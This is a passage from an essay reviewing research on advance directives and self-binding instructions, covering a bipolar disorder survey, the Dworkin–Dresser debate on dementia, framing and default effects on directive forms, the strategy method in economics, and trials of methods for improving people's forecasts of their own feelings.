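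Such a patient can separate her forecast from her instruction more easily than almost anyone else. She may correctly predict that when she is manic she will not want medication and will say so forcefully, yet still instruct others to treat her.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports an analysis of survey answers from 932 people diagnosed with bipolar disorder who were on a British charity's mailing list. The survey described a statement that a person wants her advance care plan respected even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. Asked whether such a statement was a good idea, 77 per cent answered definitely or probably yes, 13 per cent neither yes nor no, and 10 per cent probably or definitely no.

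The researchers then asked why, and 565 people gave a usable reason. Of the 463 supporters among them, 89 per cent mentioned distorted thinking. They said that illness changed how they thought and that the decisions they made when well were the ones that represented them. One described wanting to die only when depressed. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment sooner, or a gain in autonomy. One supporter who already gives staff permission to detain her wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

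Of the 65 opponents, about half had practical worries, for instance that a plan would go out of date because its author had changed her mind but not rewritten it. Forty per cent argued that their thinking in an episode was valid, and the same share objected on grounds such as rights and respect. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another enjoys being manic and considers those periods happy and productive. This person's worst behaviour comes with depression, but they expect a psychiatrist to press for treatment of both. A few opponents wanted doctors to use their own judgment at the time instead of following what one called "some guess made the previous year".

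All of these people know that they would probably disagree with the plan during an episode, but they differ about how much weight that disagreement should get. Supporters think it comes from the illness, while some opponents think it reflects their own wishes. Better forecasts would do little to settle this, although they would help with the narrower worry that a plan won't fit the next episode.

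The 77 per cent figure should be interpreted with care. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement. It asked respondents whether such statements are a good idea, not whether they would sign one. A plan that others must respect could refuse medication as well as request it, so some people who said yes may not have been asking for compulsory treatment. Gergel and colleagues discarded 56 written answers, about one in eleven, partly because it was unclear whether the writers had understood the idea. Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and people who distrust psychiatry may be less likely to join such a list or answer its emails.

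Experience of compulsory treatment doesn't seem to have turned most people against the idea. Among those who gave reasons, 36 per cent of supporters had been through at least one compulsory detention, compared with 25 per cent of opponents. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. Perhaps some people concluded from being detained that early treatment would have spared them something worse. But people angered by their detention may have been more likely to leave the mailing list. Of all respondents, 88 per cent wanted to plan their care in advance, and 64 per cent had not done so.

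### A contented patient and her earlier refusal

Unlike someone who recovers from mania, a person with advanced dementia can't judge afterwards whether overruling her was right. Philosophers have argued for decades about whose wishes should then prevail. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, had described. Margo read mystery novels, although her place in the book jumped about from day to day. She loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and painted much the same picture again and again. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo has pneumonia but signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia.

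Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguishes *experiential interests* (having enjoyable experiences) from *critical interests* (having a life that is good as a whole by one's own convictions). Margo still has experiential interests, and antibiotics would serve them. But she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so the only view of her critical interests is the one she set down earlier. Dworkin thinks she keeps those interests after forgetting them, and that respecting her autonomy means respecting the decision she made while she was still able to make it.

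The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this gives an old document too much power over a patient's current care. When Margo signed it, she may have known little about what dementia would be like for her, and unlike a patient with cancer, she can't revise it as she learns more. Dresser also doubts that most people try to give their lives the coherent shape Dworkin describes, since many live day to day and adapt. And if dementia has changed Margo enough, it is debatable whether she is still the person who signed. Dresser would have doctors focus on the patient as she is now, who enjoys her life and would be harmed by losing it.

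The evidence on forecasting supports Dresser's position on directives that refuse treatment because the person expects to be miserable. Healthy people overestimated how low dialysis patients' moods would be, and they may make the same mistake about dementia. If Margo signed her directive because she expected years of fear and humiliation, but has instead spent those years enjoying painting and sandwiches, her reason for refusing antibiotics no longer applies. Many people who rate being unable to reason or remember as worse than death rate it differently at a later interview, even though they haven't lost these abilities. Dresser would presumably say that such a judgment is too unstable to justify letting someone die.

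How much this damages Dworkin's argument depends on why we respect people's choices. If we respect them because each person is the best judge of their own good, evidence that people judge their futures badly directly weakens Margo's claim. Dworkin rejects that explanation because we also respect choices we know are bad for the chooser, such as smoking. He thinks we respect autonomy because it lets people live by their own character and convictions. A woman who wrote "I know I might be perfectly happy, and I still don't want my life to end that way" has made no forecasting error that could count against her wishes.

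But even a conviction of this kind often includes predictions. Margo might have wanted to die before her children came to remember her mainly as a patient, or before her care used up the money meant for them. Either forecast could be wrong, and her children might treasure those last years. Nobody can now ask her whether she would have kept the directive if she had known that.

Forecasting errors can also undermine the alternative that Dresser prefers. A doctor who gives Margo antibiotics because she is content is predicting how she will feel during the extra months of life, as her dementia gets worse. Her relatives are also making predictions, for someone who can't describe her own state clearly. They may mistake placidity for contentment, or confusion for distress. A directive to "treat me as long as I seem happy" leaves the forecasting to them.

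Dworkin also considers a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and then, while deranged, begs for one. Even if the doctors are sure that a transfusion would restore his reason and that he would then be appalled at what they had done, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy. Many readers who are uneasy about Margo find this easier to accept, perhaps because the Witness will recover and be able to judge the decision himself. Margo will never recover, so Dworkin has to defend her directive without any prospect that she will later approve of it.

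A person writing a directive can address Dresser's worry about ignorance by dealing with the conflict herself. Schoene-Seifert and colleagues asked people in Germany whether they would follow a directive that refused resuscitation, artificial feeding and antibiotics once the patient could no longer reliably recognise her family. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* reports that 25 per cent were unwilling to follow it when the patient developed pneumonia. The researchers then added a "meta-directive", in which the patient asked for antibiotics to be withheld even if she appeared content. This reduced the share unwilling to follow the directive to 16 per cent.

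About a third of those unwilling to follow the directive were therefore persuaded by evidence that the patient had foreseen her own contentment. Some of the rest may have doubted that she could really have imagined it, however clearly she wrote. Others may have felt that a person enjoying her life has a claim to it whatever she once signed, in which case no better-informed directive would satisfy them. The respondents were also imagining a decision about someone else, and they might want their own relatives to follow their directives more strictly.

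### Asking the same person about the same instruction

To test an instruction directly, a researcher would record what someone wants done if her preferences change, wait until they do change, and then ask whether she still stands by it. No published study appears to have done this. Ditto and the researchers in both reviews asked people again about treatments. Sehgal, Puchalski and Gergel asked how far later wishes or other people's judgment should count, but only once.

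*Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed Dutch holders of advance directives for six years to see whether their preferences changed after events in their lives and how often they altered the documents. Altering a directive is closer to withdrawing an instruction than giving a new answer on a questionnaire is. But people may leave a directive alone because they have forgotten it, or change it because they have moved house and want a different relative to speak for them.

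There is also a small body of research on how patients view compulsory psychiatric treatment afterwards. Gergel and colleagues report that a substantial proportion thought it was justified. Those patients were judging doctors' decisions, though, not a request of their own. One respondent to Gergel's survey described something closer to the missing test. Looking back on their last detention, this person agreed that doctors should act on the views the person holds when well, but had thought very differently at the time. That is a single recollection, and nobody had recorded what the person wanted before the episode.

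Bipolar disorder is the obvious condition in which to test this, because people become ill, recover and can give their opinion each time. The researcher would have to record a patient's wishes, forecasts and reasons at the start, and later show her her original words, since people often fail to notice that their wishes have changed. Suppose a woman asked for early treatment because she expected to spend her savings. If she later withdrew the request because she had never come close to spending them, that would show a bad forecast undermining an instruction. If her forecast proved right but she withdrew the request because she found being held down on a ward worse than debt, her change of mind would reflect something else she had not foreseen.

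Even then, somebody would have to decide whose judgment counts. A patient's objection during an episode can't settle the question, any more than the dying author's change of heart could. If she approves of her directive after recovering, the approval comes from the same well self who wrote it. The person who values being manic could fairly complain that only the well self gets to judge the directive. The follow-up will also miss anyone who kills herself during an episode, although preventing her death may have been the whole purpose of the directive.

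## Experiments on wording, defaults and hypothetical choices

A patient may sign a directive, fall ill, recover and say she still agrees with it, even though her answer depended heavily on how the choice was presented. If the form had listed the options in another order, or a nurse had talked about the chance of dying instead of the chance of surviving, she might have signed the opposite and later agreed with that. Asking her again wouldn't reveal this, because she would be looking back on the answer she happened to give. Researchers can test for it by randomly assigning people to different wordings and comparing their answers.

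### Survival and mortality

In the best-known medical example, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and her colleagues asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many of every 100 patients would be alive at each stage, and others how many would be dead.

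| Of 100 patients | After treatment | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: alive | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Surgery: dead | 10 | 32 | 66 |
| Radiation: alive | 100 | 77 | 22 |
| Radiation: dead | 0 | 23 | 78 |

The "alive" and "dead" rows give the same facts. Surgery kills some patients early, but more patients live for five years after surgery than after radiation. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* reports that 18 per cent chose radiation after reading the survival figures and 44 per cent after reading the mortality figures. Tversky and Kahneman think a fall from 10 deaths to none looks bigger than a rise from 90 survivors to 100. The effect was no smaller among experienced doctors than among patients.

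Tversky and Kahneman use the case to show that people violate invariance. Under this principle, a person should make the same choice whichever way a problem is described, provided she would agree, on reflection, that the problem is the same.

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found an even larger difference. Among those who read survival figures, 81.3 per cent chose surgery, compared with 20.0 per cent of those who read mortality figures. But several students complained about the arithmetic. They had read the 32 deaths by the end of the first year as additional to the 10 during treatment, and the 66 as additional to both, which makes 108 deaths among 100 patients.

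Macchi and Zulato therefore rewrote the mortality version to say that 10 patients die during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. They also made the survival version clearer that each group of survivors came from the one before. In a new group of 180 students, the original wording again produced a large gap, with 64.4 per cent choosing surgery in the survival version and 22.2 per cent in the mortality version. With the clearer wording, the figures were 73.3 and 71.1 per cent.

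In a third experiment, all 430 participants received mortality figures. Of those who chose radiation under the original wording, 45 per cent cited its long-term benefit, although radiation has the worse five-year survival. These people seem to have had a reasonable preference, for the treatment that keeps most patients alive longest, but to have misread the figures.

This doesn't explain the whole effect. Only 45 students read each of the clearer versions, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 points. The gap in the first Milan experiment was also more than twice the one Tversky and Kahneman report. This suggests that misreading was more common in Milan and may account for less of the 1982 result.

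In another famous framing problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to prefer the certain programme when the text describes lives saved, and the gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* reports repeats of 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. This framing effect was among the ten that replicated, while the other three failed or gave only weak results.

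The psychologist David Mandel suspected that readers take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", and he found a smaller framing effect when the text said "exactly 200". The research blog Data Colada repeated his test with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong effect with "exactly". So framing effects are real, but anyone who finds one in a new question should first check that people understood the question.

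### Boxes marked in advance

These participants only imagined being ill. *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 132 patients who had incurable lung or chest diseases and no existing directive. The researchers randomly gave each patient one of three versions of a real directive, and 95 patients completed and returned theirs. One version had an X already marking a plan of care aimed at relieving pain and suffering, another had an X marking a plan aimed at extending life, and the third had no mark. Patients could cross out a marked option and choose another, and a nurse showed them how.

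*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports a larger trial by Halpern's group, with 492 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics. For each trial, the table gives the share who chose comfort-oriented care. It also gives the share among everyone assigned a form, counting patients who never returned one as not having chosen comfort-oriented care.

| | Comfort marked | Nothing marked | Life extension marked |
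|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, completed forms | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| First trial, everyone assigned | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| Second trial, completed forms | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| Second trial, everyone assigned | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

*Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports a similar experiment with cancer patients in China. When the form had comfort care already marked, 32.6 per cent chose it, compared with 16.3 per cent when nothing was marked. Far fewer patients chose comfort care in this experiment than in the Pennsylvania one, but marking it in advance still doubled the share who did.

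After the first trial, an investigator phoned the 95 patients who had returned forms, explained how the other versions differed, read their choices back to them and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Two decided to reconsider. One sent in a new form that changed only the person who would make decisions for him, and the other had not returned one by the end of the study. Two months later, patients in all three groups were about equally satisfied with their planning.

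Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life and are content to let a form guide them. This is probably true of some, and the figures give a rough idea of how many. In the first trial, 43 per cent chose comfort even though they had to cross out the other option, and 23 per cent didn't choose it even though the form had it marked. Assuming nobody went against a form just to be contrary, the remaining 34 per cent would have accepted whichever option was marked. In the second trial, the same calculation gives 26 per cent. So about two thirds or more of the patients who returned forms would apparently have given the same answer on either version. But nobody can tell from a single completed form which kind of patient filled it in.

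The phone calls are weaker evidence than they seem because a completed form needed two witnesses or a notary, and a seriously ill person with a mild preference might not want to go through that again. As with Pettigrew's nudges, the patients' approval also can't show which version gave better answers, since patients were content with their choices whichever version they got.

In the second trial, the marks changed what patients wrote, but the groups did not differ in quality of life, place of death or the cost of hospital care, and neither marked form reduced the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital. One likely reason is that only about half the patients returned a valid form, so the marks changed the share of patients choosing comfort care by just 12 percentage points across the whole sample.

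Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) suggest another reason, which is that people don't trust choices made on a form with an option already marked. They had 1,706 people play patients and spouses. The patients filled in a directive that came with either comfort care already marked or nothing marked, and the spouses learned which version the patient had used. Everyone then imagined that the patient was dying but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter, and decided whether to accept life-sustaining treatment after all.

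Patients and spouses were more likely to overturn a patient's choice of comfort care if that option had already been marked on the form. If the patient had crossed out a different marked option to choose comfort care, they overturned the choice no more often than one made on an unmarked form. This was only role-play, with a scenario designed to tempt people away from comfort care, but the pattern makes sense. Some people who choose comfort care when it is already marked barely prefer it, while anyone who crosses out a mark to choose it has shown that she cares about the choice.

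### Saying and paying

Economists have measured another gap, called *hypothetical bias*, between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real. For example, someone can say she would pay £20 to protect a wetland without having to hand over the money. When a researcher asks for actual payment, people in a similar group usually offer less.

How much people overstate their valuations in hypothetical choices depends heavily on whether one uses the mean or the median. John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experiments in 2001 and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about 3 on average. James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies in 2005 and found a median ratio of only 1.35. At that ratio, people who say they would pay £13.50 actually pay £10. A few studies with very large ratios pull the mean up, so the median is a better guide to an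 ordinary survey.

An overstatement of 35 per cent doesn't change how options rank if it applies equally to all of them, but it may not apply equally when one option makes the speaker look good. A woman who tells her assistant to hold her to her vegetarianism feels principled straight away, but she won't face the restriction until April, if at all. People may therefore endorse strict instructions more readily in a survey than they would if somebody were going to carry them out. The survey on self-binding directives has this weakness.

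But an instruction question need not be hypothetical in this sense. If the assistant really will withhold the chicken, the woman's answer has consequences, though only if her wishes change. Economists have a method for studying real but conditional choices like hers.

### Choosing in advance for each contingency

In the *strategy method*, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967, a player says beforehand what she will do in each possible situation, and the experimenter carries out whichever instruction applies. In the usual alternative, which economists call direct response, she chooses only when a situation arises.

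A game by Charness and Rabin shows why researchers like the method of asking for choices in advance. The first player could end the game with 550 units for each player or hand the decision to a second player. The second player would then choose between 400 each and a split that gave the first player 750 and herself 375. Only 5 of 66 first players handed the decision over. Because the experimenters asked in advance, they learned what all 66 second players would do, rather than only the 5 who were handed the decision.

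Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods. Of these, 16 found no difference in behaviour, 4 found a difference and 9 gave mixed results. Most compared different groups of players, so they show that people in general behave much the same under either method. They don't show that each person sticks to her plan, because two people could depart from their plans in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

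A few experiments followed the same people.

| What players decided in advance | How often they departed from it |
|---|---|
| Whether to insure their winnings | 2 of 63 people (3%) |
| The lowest share of a sum they would accept | 5.9% of decisions |
| How much to give back to someone who trusted them | 12 of 80 people (15%) |
| Whether to cooperate with the next player | 3 of 31 people (10%) |
| The same, after the experimenter recommended a strategy | 8 of 30 people (27%) |

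These rates are low, but Brandts and Charness point out that some of the consistency may come from a dislike of changing one's mind. The 15 per cent who changed how much they gave back seem to have made ordinary mistakes, because half gave more than planned and half gave less. Earlier research had put the natural rate of error in such choices at 15 to 25 per cent.

The harsh strategy recommended in the last row told players to stop cooperating once another player had failed to cooperate. Some players adopted it but relented when the time came to carry it out. With so few people, the difference between 10 and 27 per cent could be chance, but it resembles what Cloughesy and colleagues found with marked forms. People may give up an instruction more easily if someone else suggested it than if they thought of it themselves.

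People depart most from their plans, or at least from what others plan, when they are angry. In one game where punishing a selfish player cost little, 42 per cent of players did so after seeing the selfish move, but none of those who decided in advance chose to. In another, 56 per cent of players punished a broken promise after it happened, compared with 28 per cent of those who decided in advance. Brandts and Charness count five comparisons involving punishment or the rejection of unfair offers, and all five found more of it when players responded to an actual move. If the method made no difference, the chance of all five pointing that way would be 1 in 32.

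People can also be more generous when they decide in the moment. In a game where one player could trust another with all her money, the trusted players gave back an average of 12.6 units when they had just received the money and 7.4 when they decided beforehand. However, most of the comparisons involving rewards or cooperation found no difference.

A later paper, *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method*, argues that the two methods are equivalent if the payoffs from choosing in advance are a rescaled version of the payoffs from choosing at the time. They could stop being equivalent if, say, a player enjoys announcing that she would punish a cheat, because she gets that enjoyment even if nobody cheats her. The paper also cites experiments by García-Pola and colleagues (2020) and by Chen and Schonger (2023) in which the methods led researchers to different conclusions, so the methods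 may disagree in a new game despite their good record in the 2011 survey.

These experiments come closest, of all those on hypothetical questions, to testing instructions about changed wishes. The player gives an instruction for a situation that may never arise, knowing that somebody will carry it out if it does. In several of the experiments, she can then take it back.

Unlike someone whose preferences change, she keeps the same values. She learns what the other player has done, which she had already considered as a possibility, and she still wants money, fairness or revenge in roughly the same proportions as ten minutes earlier. Her situation is also easy to describe completely. If she is told "The other player offers you 3 units out of 10", she only has to imagine how it will feel, whereas "You no longer think it is wrong to kill animals" leaves out almost everything she would need to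 know.

Anger is a partial exception, because an angry player wants something she didn't want before. The results for punishment are therefore probably the most relevant, and they are the least reassuring. Even these results don't show that the planned answers were mistaken. A player who decides in advance not to punish may have underestimated how angry she would be, or she may have known and preferred not to act on it. The same uncertainty applies to the office workers who ordered apples.

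### Whether there was a preference to find

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question makes prominent. Halpern and colleagues apply this to end-of-life care, because people seldom make such choices and rarely learn whether they chose well. In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Halpern says the second trial shows that patients' choices "do not necessarily reflect deep-seated, well-ordered values".

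The rival view is that people do have preferences and that questions measure them imprecisely. Purely random error can't explain the results on marked forms, because it would have affected all the groups alike, but a consistent bias towards the marked option could. Suppose each patient leans towards comfort or towards a longer life by some amount between 0 and 10, and a mark on the form is worth 3. A patient who leans towards comfort by 8 will choose it on any form, and one who leans towards it by 1 will choose whatever the form has marked. If about a third of patients lean by less than 3, this produces much the same figures as Halpern's first trial, even though every patient had a preference before seeing the form.

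To separate the two views, a researcher would have to see patients before and after they fill in the form. She could first ask them in several ways how strongly they lean, without offering any marked option. Their answers should predict who later accepts a marked option and who crosses it out if the leanings are real, but should predict very little if patients make up their answers on the spot.

Six months later, she could give everyone an unmarked form. If the measurement view is right, the mark affected only the first form, so the groups should now give the same answers on average. If patients constructed a preference and then kept it, those who had comfort marked the first time should still choose it more often. They might also do this just to be consistent with what they had signed, so she should also ask questions they wouldn't connect with the form, such as how many weeks of life they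 would give up to avoid a certain amount of pain.

The existing evidence doesn't fully fit either view. Macchi and Zulato's students seem to have had a real preference but misread the numbers, because clearer numbers removed the disagreement. The patients who crossed out a mark presumably had a preference too. But *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* (2019) reports that encouraging seriously ill patients to deliberate changed neither the content nor the quality of their decisions. Deliberation should have helped if these patients had settled preferences and were just reporting them carelessly, though they might already have been answering as carefully as they could.

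Many treatment wishes are fairly stable over a month or a year, but this doesn't settle whether people held them before being asked, since people can remember an answer they once made up.

The same person may have a settled preference about one thing and none about another. The woman in the grocery example has refused meat at every meal for years, and a change of wording is unlikely to make her choose it now. But she may never have considered what should happen if she stops caring. She has probably faced that question less often than Halpern's patients had thought about dying, and she will get even less feedback on her answer. If Slovic is right about when people construct their preferences, we should most expect them to do so when giving instructions about their own changed values.

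### Growing to want something and drifting into it

An assistant could ask her, "If you grow to want meat again, should I order it?" or "If you drift into wanting meat again, should I order it?" "Grow" suggests a change for the better, as in growing wiser, while "drift" suggests a change for the worse, as in drifting into debt. The two questions would probably get different answers, but none of the experimenters discussed here varied how a question described a change in the person's own wishes.

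A difference between the answers would not necessarily be a framing effect. Invariance applies only to descriptions that the person would, on reflection, accept as describing the same thing. "Thirty-four of 100 are alive" and "66 of 100 are dead" meet that condition. "Grow" and "drift" may not, because a woman who hears "grow" may imagine that she has thought the matter over, while one who hears "drift" may imagine that she has simply become lazy. She could reasonably want the chicken ordered in the first case and a reminder in the second.

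A good test would therefore vary the verb and the story separately. Half the participants would read only that their wishes had changed. The other half would also read how it happened, for example that they had spent two months reading about the minds of birds and had concluded it was not wrong to eat them. Within each half, the question would use "grown to want", "drifted into wanting" or simply "come to want".

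If the verb affected answers only when there was no story, people were using it to guess the cause, and stating the cause would fix the problem. If it still affected answers when everyone had read the same story, that would be a true framing effect, and an assistant could not treat either answer as simply the woman's own. To have a good chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 60 per cent in the share who want a reminder, a researcher would need about 390 people for each version of the question, or more than 2,300 for all six.

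## Trials of methods for improving people's forecasts

Telling people how a change came about gives them a better picture of it, but they still have to imagine what life would be like afterwards. Psychologists and doctors have tried several ways of helping them do this. Their trials have often shown that people's answers changed, which doesn't establish that the answers became more accurate. Suppose a woman expects her life in a care home to be 3 out of 10, and after a forecasting exercise she expects it to be 6. Her forecast has improved only if her life there would really be above 4.5. If it would be 4, the exercise has doubled her error from 1 point to 2.

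Only her feelings after the move could settle this. Such checks are easy after a football game but rarely possible with kidney failure, so most proper checks concern minor events.

### Describing an ordinary day

Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, tested an exercise meant to counter people's narrow focus on a single event. The participants were 88 football fans at two universities in Virginia whose teams were due to play each other. A month or two before the game, the fans predicted how happy they would be on the days after a win and after a loss. Before making these predictions, about half of them filled in a diary for a weekday soon after the game. They estimated how long they would spend on activities such as studying and eating, then wrote down what they expected to be doing in each of the 24 hours.

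The fans who filled in the diary expected the result to affect them less over the following three days, though not on the day itself. They also expected to think about the game less. But nobody asked these fans how they felt afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the diary made their forecasts more accurate.

Two years later, the researchers asked 263 fans at the same universities about their happiness on the Mondays and Tuesdays after games. Their happiness hardly depended on whether their team had won. Some also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game. So the diary had probably moved forecasts in the right direction, although these were different fans and different games.

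The researchers also followed 27 fans who made forecasts and then reported their general happiness the day after their team won. The table compares their forecasts and later reports with their happiness at the time of the forecast, on a nine-point scale.

| | Expected change in happiness | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| No diary | +1.43 | −0.14 |
| Diary | +0.08 | −0.54 |

The average error was 0.62 points with the diary and 1.57 without it. With so few people, even a difference this large fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance, although a test designed around the exact pattern the researchers had predicted did reach it. The diary group also happened to be happier at the start (7.46 compared with 6.71), which left less room to predict a rise. If the diary group had expected to reach 8.14, as the fans without a diary did, they would have predicted a rise of only 0.68.

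A bigger worry is that the diary moves people towards predicting no change, which is about right for a football game. Anything that made the fans' predictions more moderate would have made them look more accurate. Severe disability often lowers well-being for years, so the same exercise could lead someone imagining it to predict too little change.

With illness, though, exercises against narrow focus seem to do little. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) compared them with exercises that drew attention to adaptation. Walsh and Ayton (2009) report in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* that the exercises against narrow focus had a limited effect, in line with several other studies, while those on adaptation reduced the bias in people's forecasts.

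### Remembering that people adapt

In an adaptation exercise, people think about how they have coped with bad events before they judge an illness or disability. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, tested one in an online survey of 359 people. Respondents compared programmes that would save healthy people with programmes that would save people with paraplegia. Some respondents considered patients who already had paraplegia, and others considered patients who would develop it as they were saved. Before comparing the programmes, half of each group considered their own ability to adapt emotionally to bad events in general and to paraplegia.

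The exercise raised the value people placed on saving patients with paraplegia, relative to saving healthy people. It also narrowed the gap between the values they placed on saving patients who already had paraplegia and those who would newly develop it to no more than 2 per cent. This makes sense if people had been thinking mainly of the terrible first months, which only the new patients still faced.

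Respondents may instead have changed their answers because, after spending several minutes thinking about how well people cope with paraplegia, they felt awkward about ranking those people's lives below others'. They could have done this without expecting paraplegia to feel any better. The survey had no later experience to compare the answers with, and the statistical evidence was only moderately strong.

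The same three researchers reported a larger trial in *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (2008), in which 1,117 Americans rated life with four chronic conditions. The adaptation exercise made no difference to their ratings. The conditions and rating method differed from those in the earlier trial, so the earlier result may still hold for paraplegia, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

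### Asking someone who has been there

Attempts to train people to imagine the future more accurately have mostly failed, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert therefore recommends relying on somebody else's experience (*surrogation*). *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 25 women about to go on a five-minute speed date. Some predicted how much they would enjoy the date after seeing the man's profile and photograph. Others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large, yet three quarters of the women thought the profile would have been the better guide.

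This experiment has a possible flaw. After making her forecast, each woman was shown the information she had not yet seen, so all of them knew the other woman's opinion before the date. If that opinion affected how much they enjoyed the date, it would have brought their enjoyment closer to the forecasts based on it.

In another experiment, 88 students wrote a story and expected someone to use it to classify their personality as one of three types. They all received the same unflattering result, which described, for example, people whose partners tend to leave them for somebody better. Students who had read only how one other student felt about this result made errors 63 per cent smaller when forecasting their own feelings than those who had read descriptions of all three types. In a summary of their National Science Foundation grant, the Harvard investigators also report similar results in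 Korea. They found that strangers' reports were as useful as friends' reports, although people expected friends to be better guides.

These experiments did check forecasts against later feelings, so using other people's reports is the best-supported method here. However, the forecasts were more accurate when people knew nothing about the event beyond those reports, and nobody deciding about dialysis is in that position.

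Walsh and Ayton tested what happens when people have both a description of an illness and a happiness rating from patients who have it. They asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine that a doctor had told them they were ill, and to predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Some learned that ten people who had lived with the condition for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 on average, a figure taken from a real sample of patients. In a second study, Walsh and Ayton gave other people an invented rating of 2.5.

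| What people learned | Predicted happiness |
|---|---|
| Description only | 3.83 |
| Description and the true rating of 6.5 | 4.36 |
| True rating of 6.5 only | 5.69 |
| Description and the invented rating of 2.5 | 3.36 |
| Invented rating of 2.5 only | 3.20 |

If the patients' rating is taken as the right answer, the true report closed about 70 per cent of the gap between that rating and people's forecasts when they had no other information, but only 20 per cent when they also read the description. Among people who read the description, the invented report lowered forecasts by 0.47 points, almost as much as the true one had raised them. Participants could not tell which report was genuine. If Walsh and Ayton had measured only whether a report changed people's answers, they would have counted the false one as a success too.

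People continued to discount reports even when they had no obvious reason to. In another study, Walsh and Ayton invented an illness called piciloma, so nobody could know about it beforehand. Raising the patients' reported happiness from 3 to 7 raised forecasts by 1.9 points among people who read no description and by 0.8 among those who read one. Whether the report came from 10 patients or 1,000 made no difference to other respondents.

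Some of this caution may be sensible, because the kidney patients may have used the happiness scale differently from healthy students. If so, the students who doubted the figure of 6.5 were more accurate than they appear. Still, people who ignore the difference between 10 patients and 1,000 are probably not weighing the evidence very carefully.

### When her values would change in her own way

Gilbert thinks one person's report of an experience can help another predict how they would feel, because people's likes are so similar. Nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies. This similarity is a good reason to trust a stranger's report about a cold bath, but a weaker reason to trust one about giving up a moral conviction.

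Suppose the woman in the grocery example asks ten former vegetarians how they feel about eating meat again, and their average answer is 6.5 out of 9. That average could come from five answers of 6 and five of 7, or from five of 9 and five of 4. In the second case, nobody's answer is close to the average, and she needs to know what separates the contented people from the unhappy ones. She is also asking only people who call themselves former vegetarians. Someone who eats meat but still thinks it wrong might not call himself that, and might feel much worse.

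Asking what changed their minds would help her. People persuaded by an argument may feel differently from people who gave in because their new partner cooked meat every night. If she can guess how she would come to change, she can look for people with a similar history. Walsh and Ayton suggest testing whether people give more weight to reports from those who resemble them. Given the finding about friends and strangers, however, resemblance may improve a forecast less than one would expect.

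The reports also come from people who already have the values she is worried about acquiring. If a former vegetarian loves roast chicken, that is good evidence that she might enjoy it too. But if she thinks killing birds is wrong, his enjoyment gives her little reason to want the assistant to order it for her.

### Showing people advanced dementia

People with advanced dementia can't give reports of this kind, so the physician Angelo Volandes and several other researchers have made films showing the condition. According to *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, the films explain that the disease can't be cured and that patients become unable to talk, walk or feed themselves. They also explain what doctors can aim for, such as prolonging life or keeping the patient comfortable, and which treatments go with each aim.

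*Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* summarises a trial by El-Jawahri and colleagues (2016) of 246 hospital patients with advanced heart failure. All of them heard a description of the possible goals of care, and half also watched a six-minute video and received a planning checklist. Of the patients who got the video and checklist, 68 per cent said they would forgo CPR, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. They also averaged 4.1 on a test of knowledge, while the other patients averaged 3.0.

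The knowledge test shows that the patients learned something, though they may not have learned it all from the video, since they also had the checklist. But a patient can know what CPR involves and still misjudge how she would feel after surviving it. The trial doesn't show whether the additional patients who refused CPR had forecast their feelings correctly or had only become more frightened.

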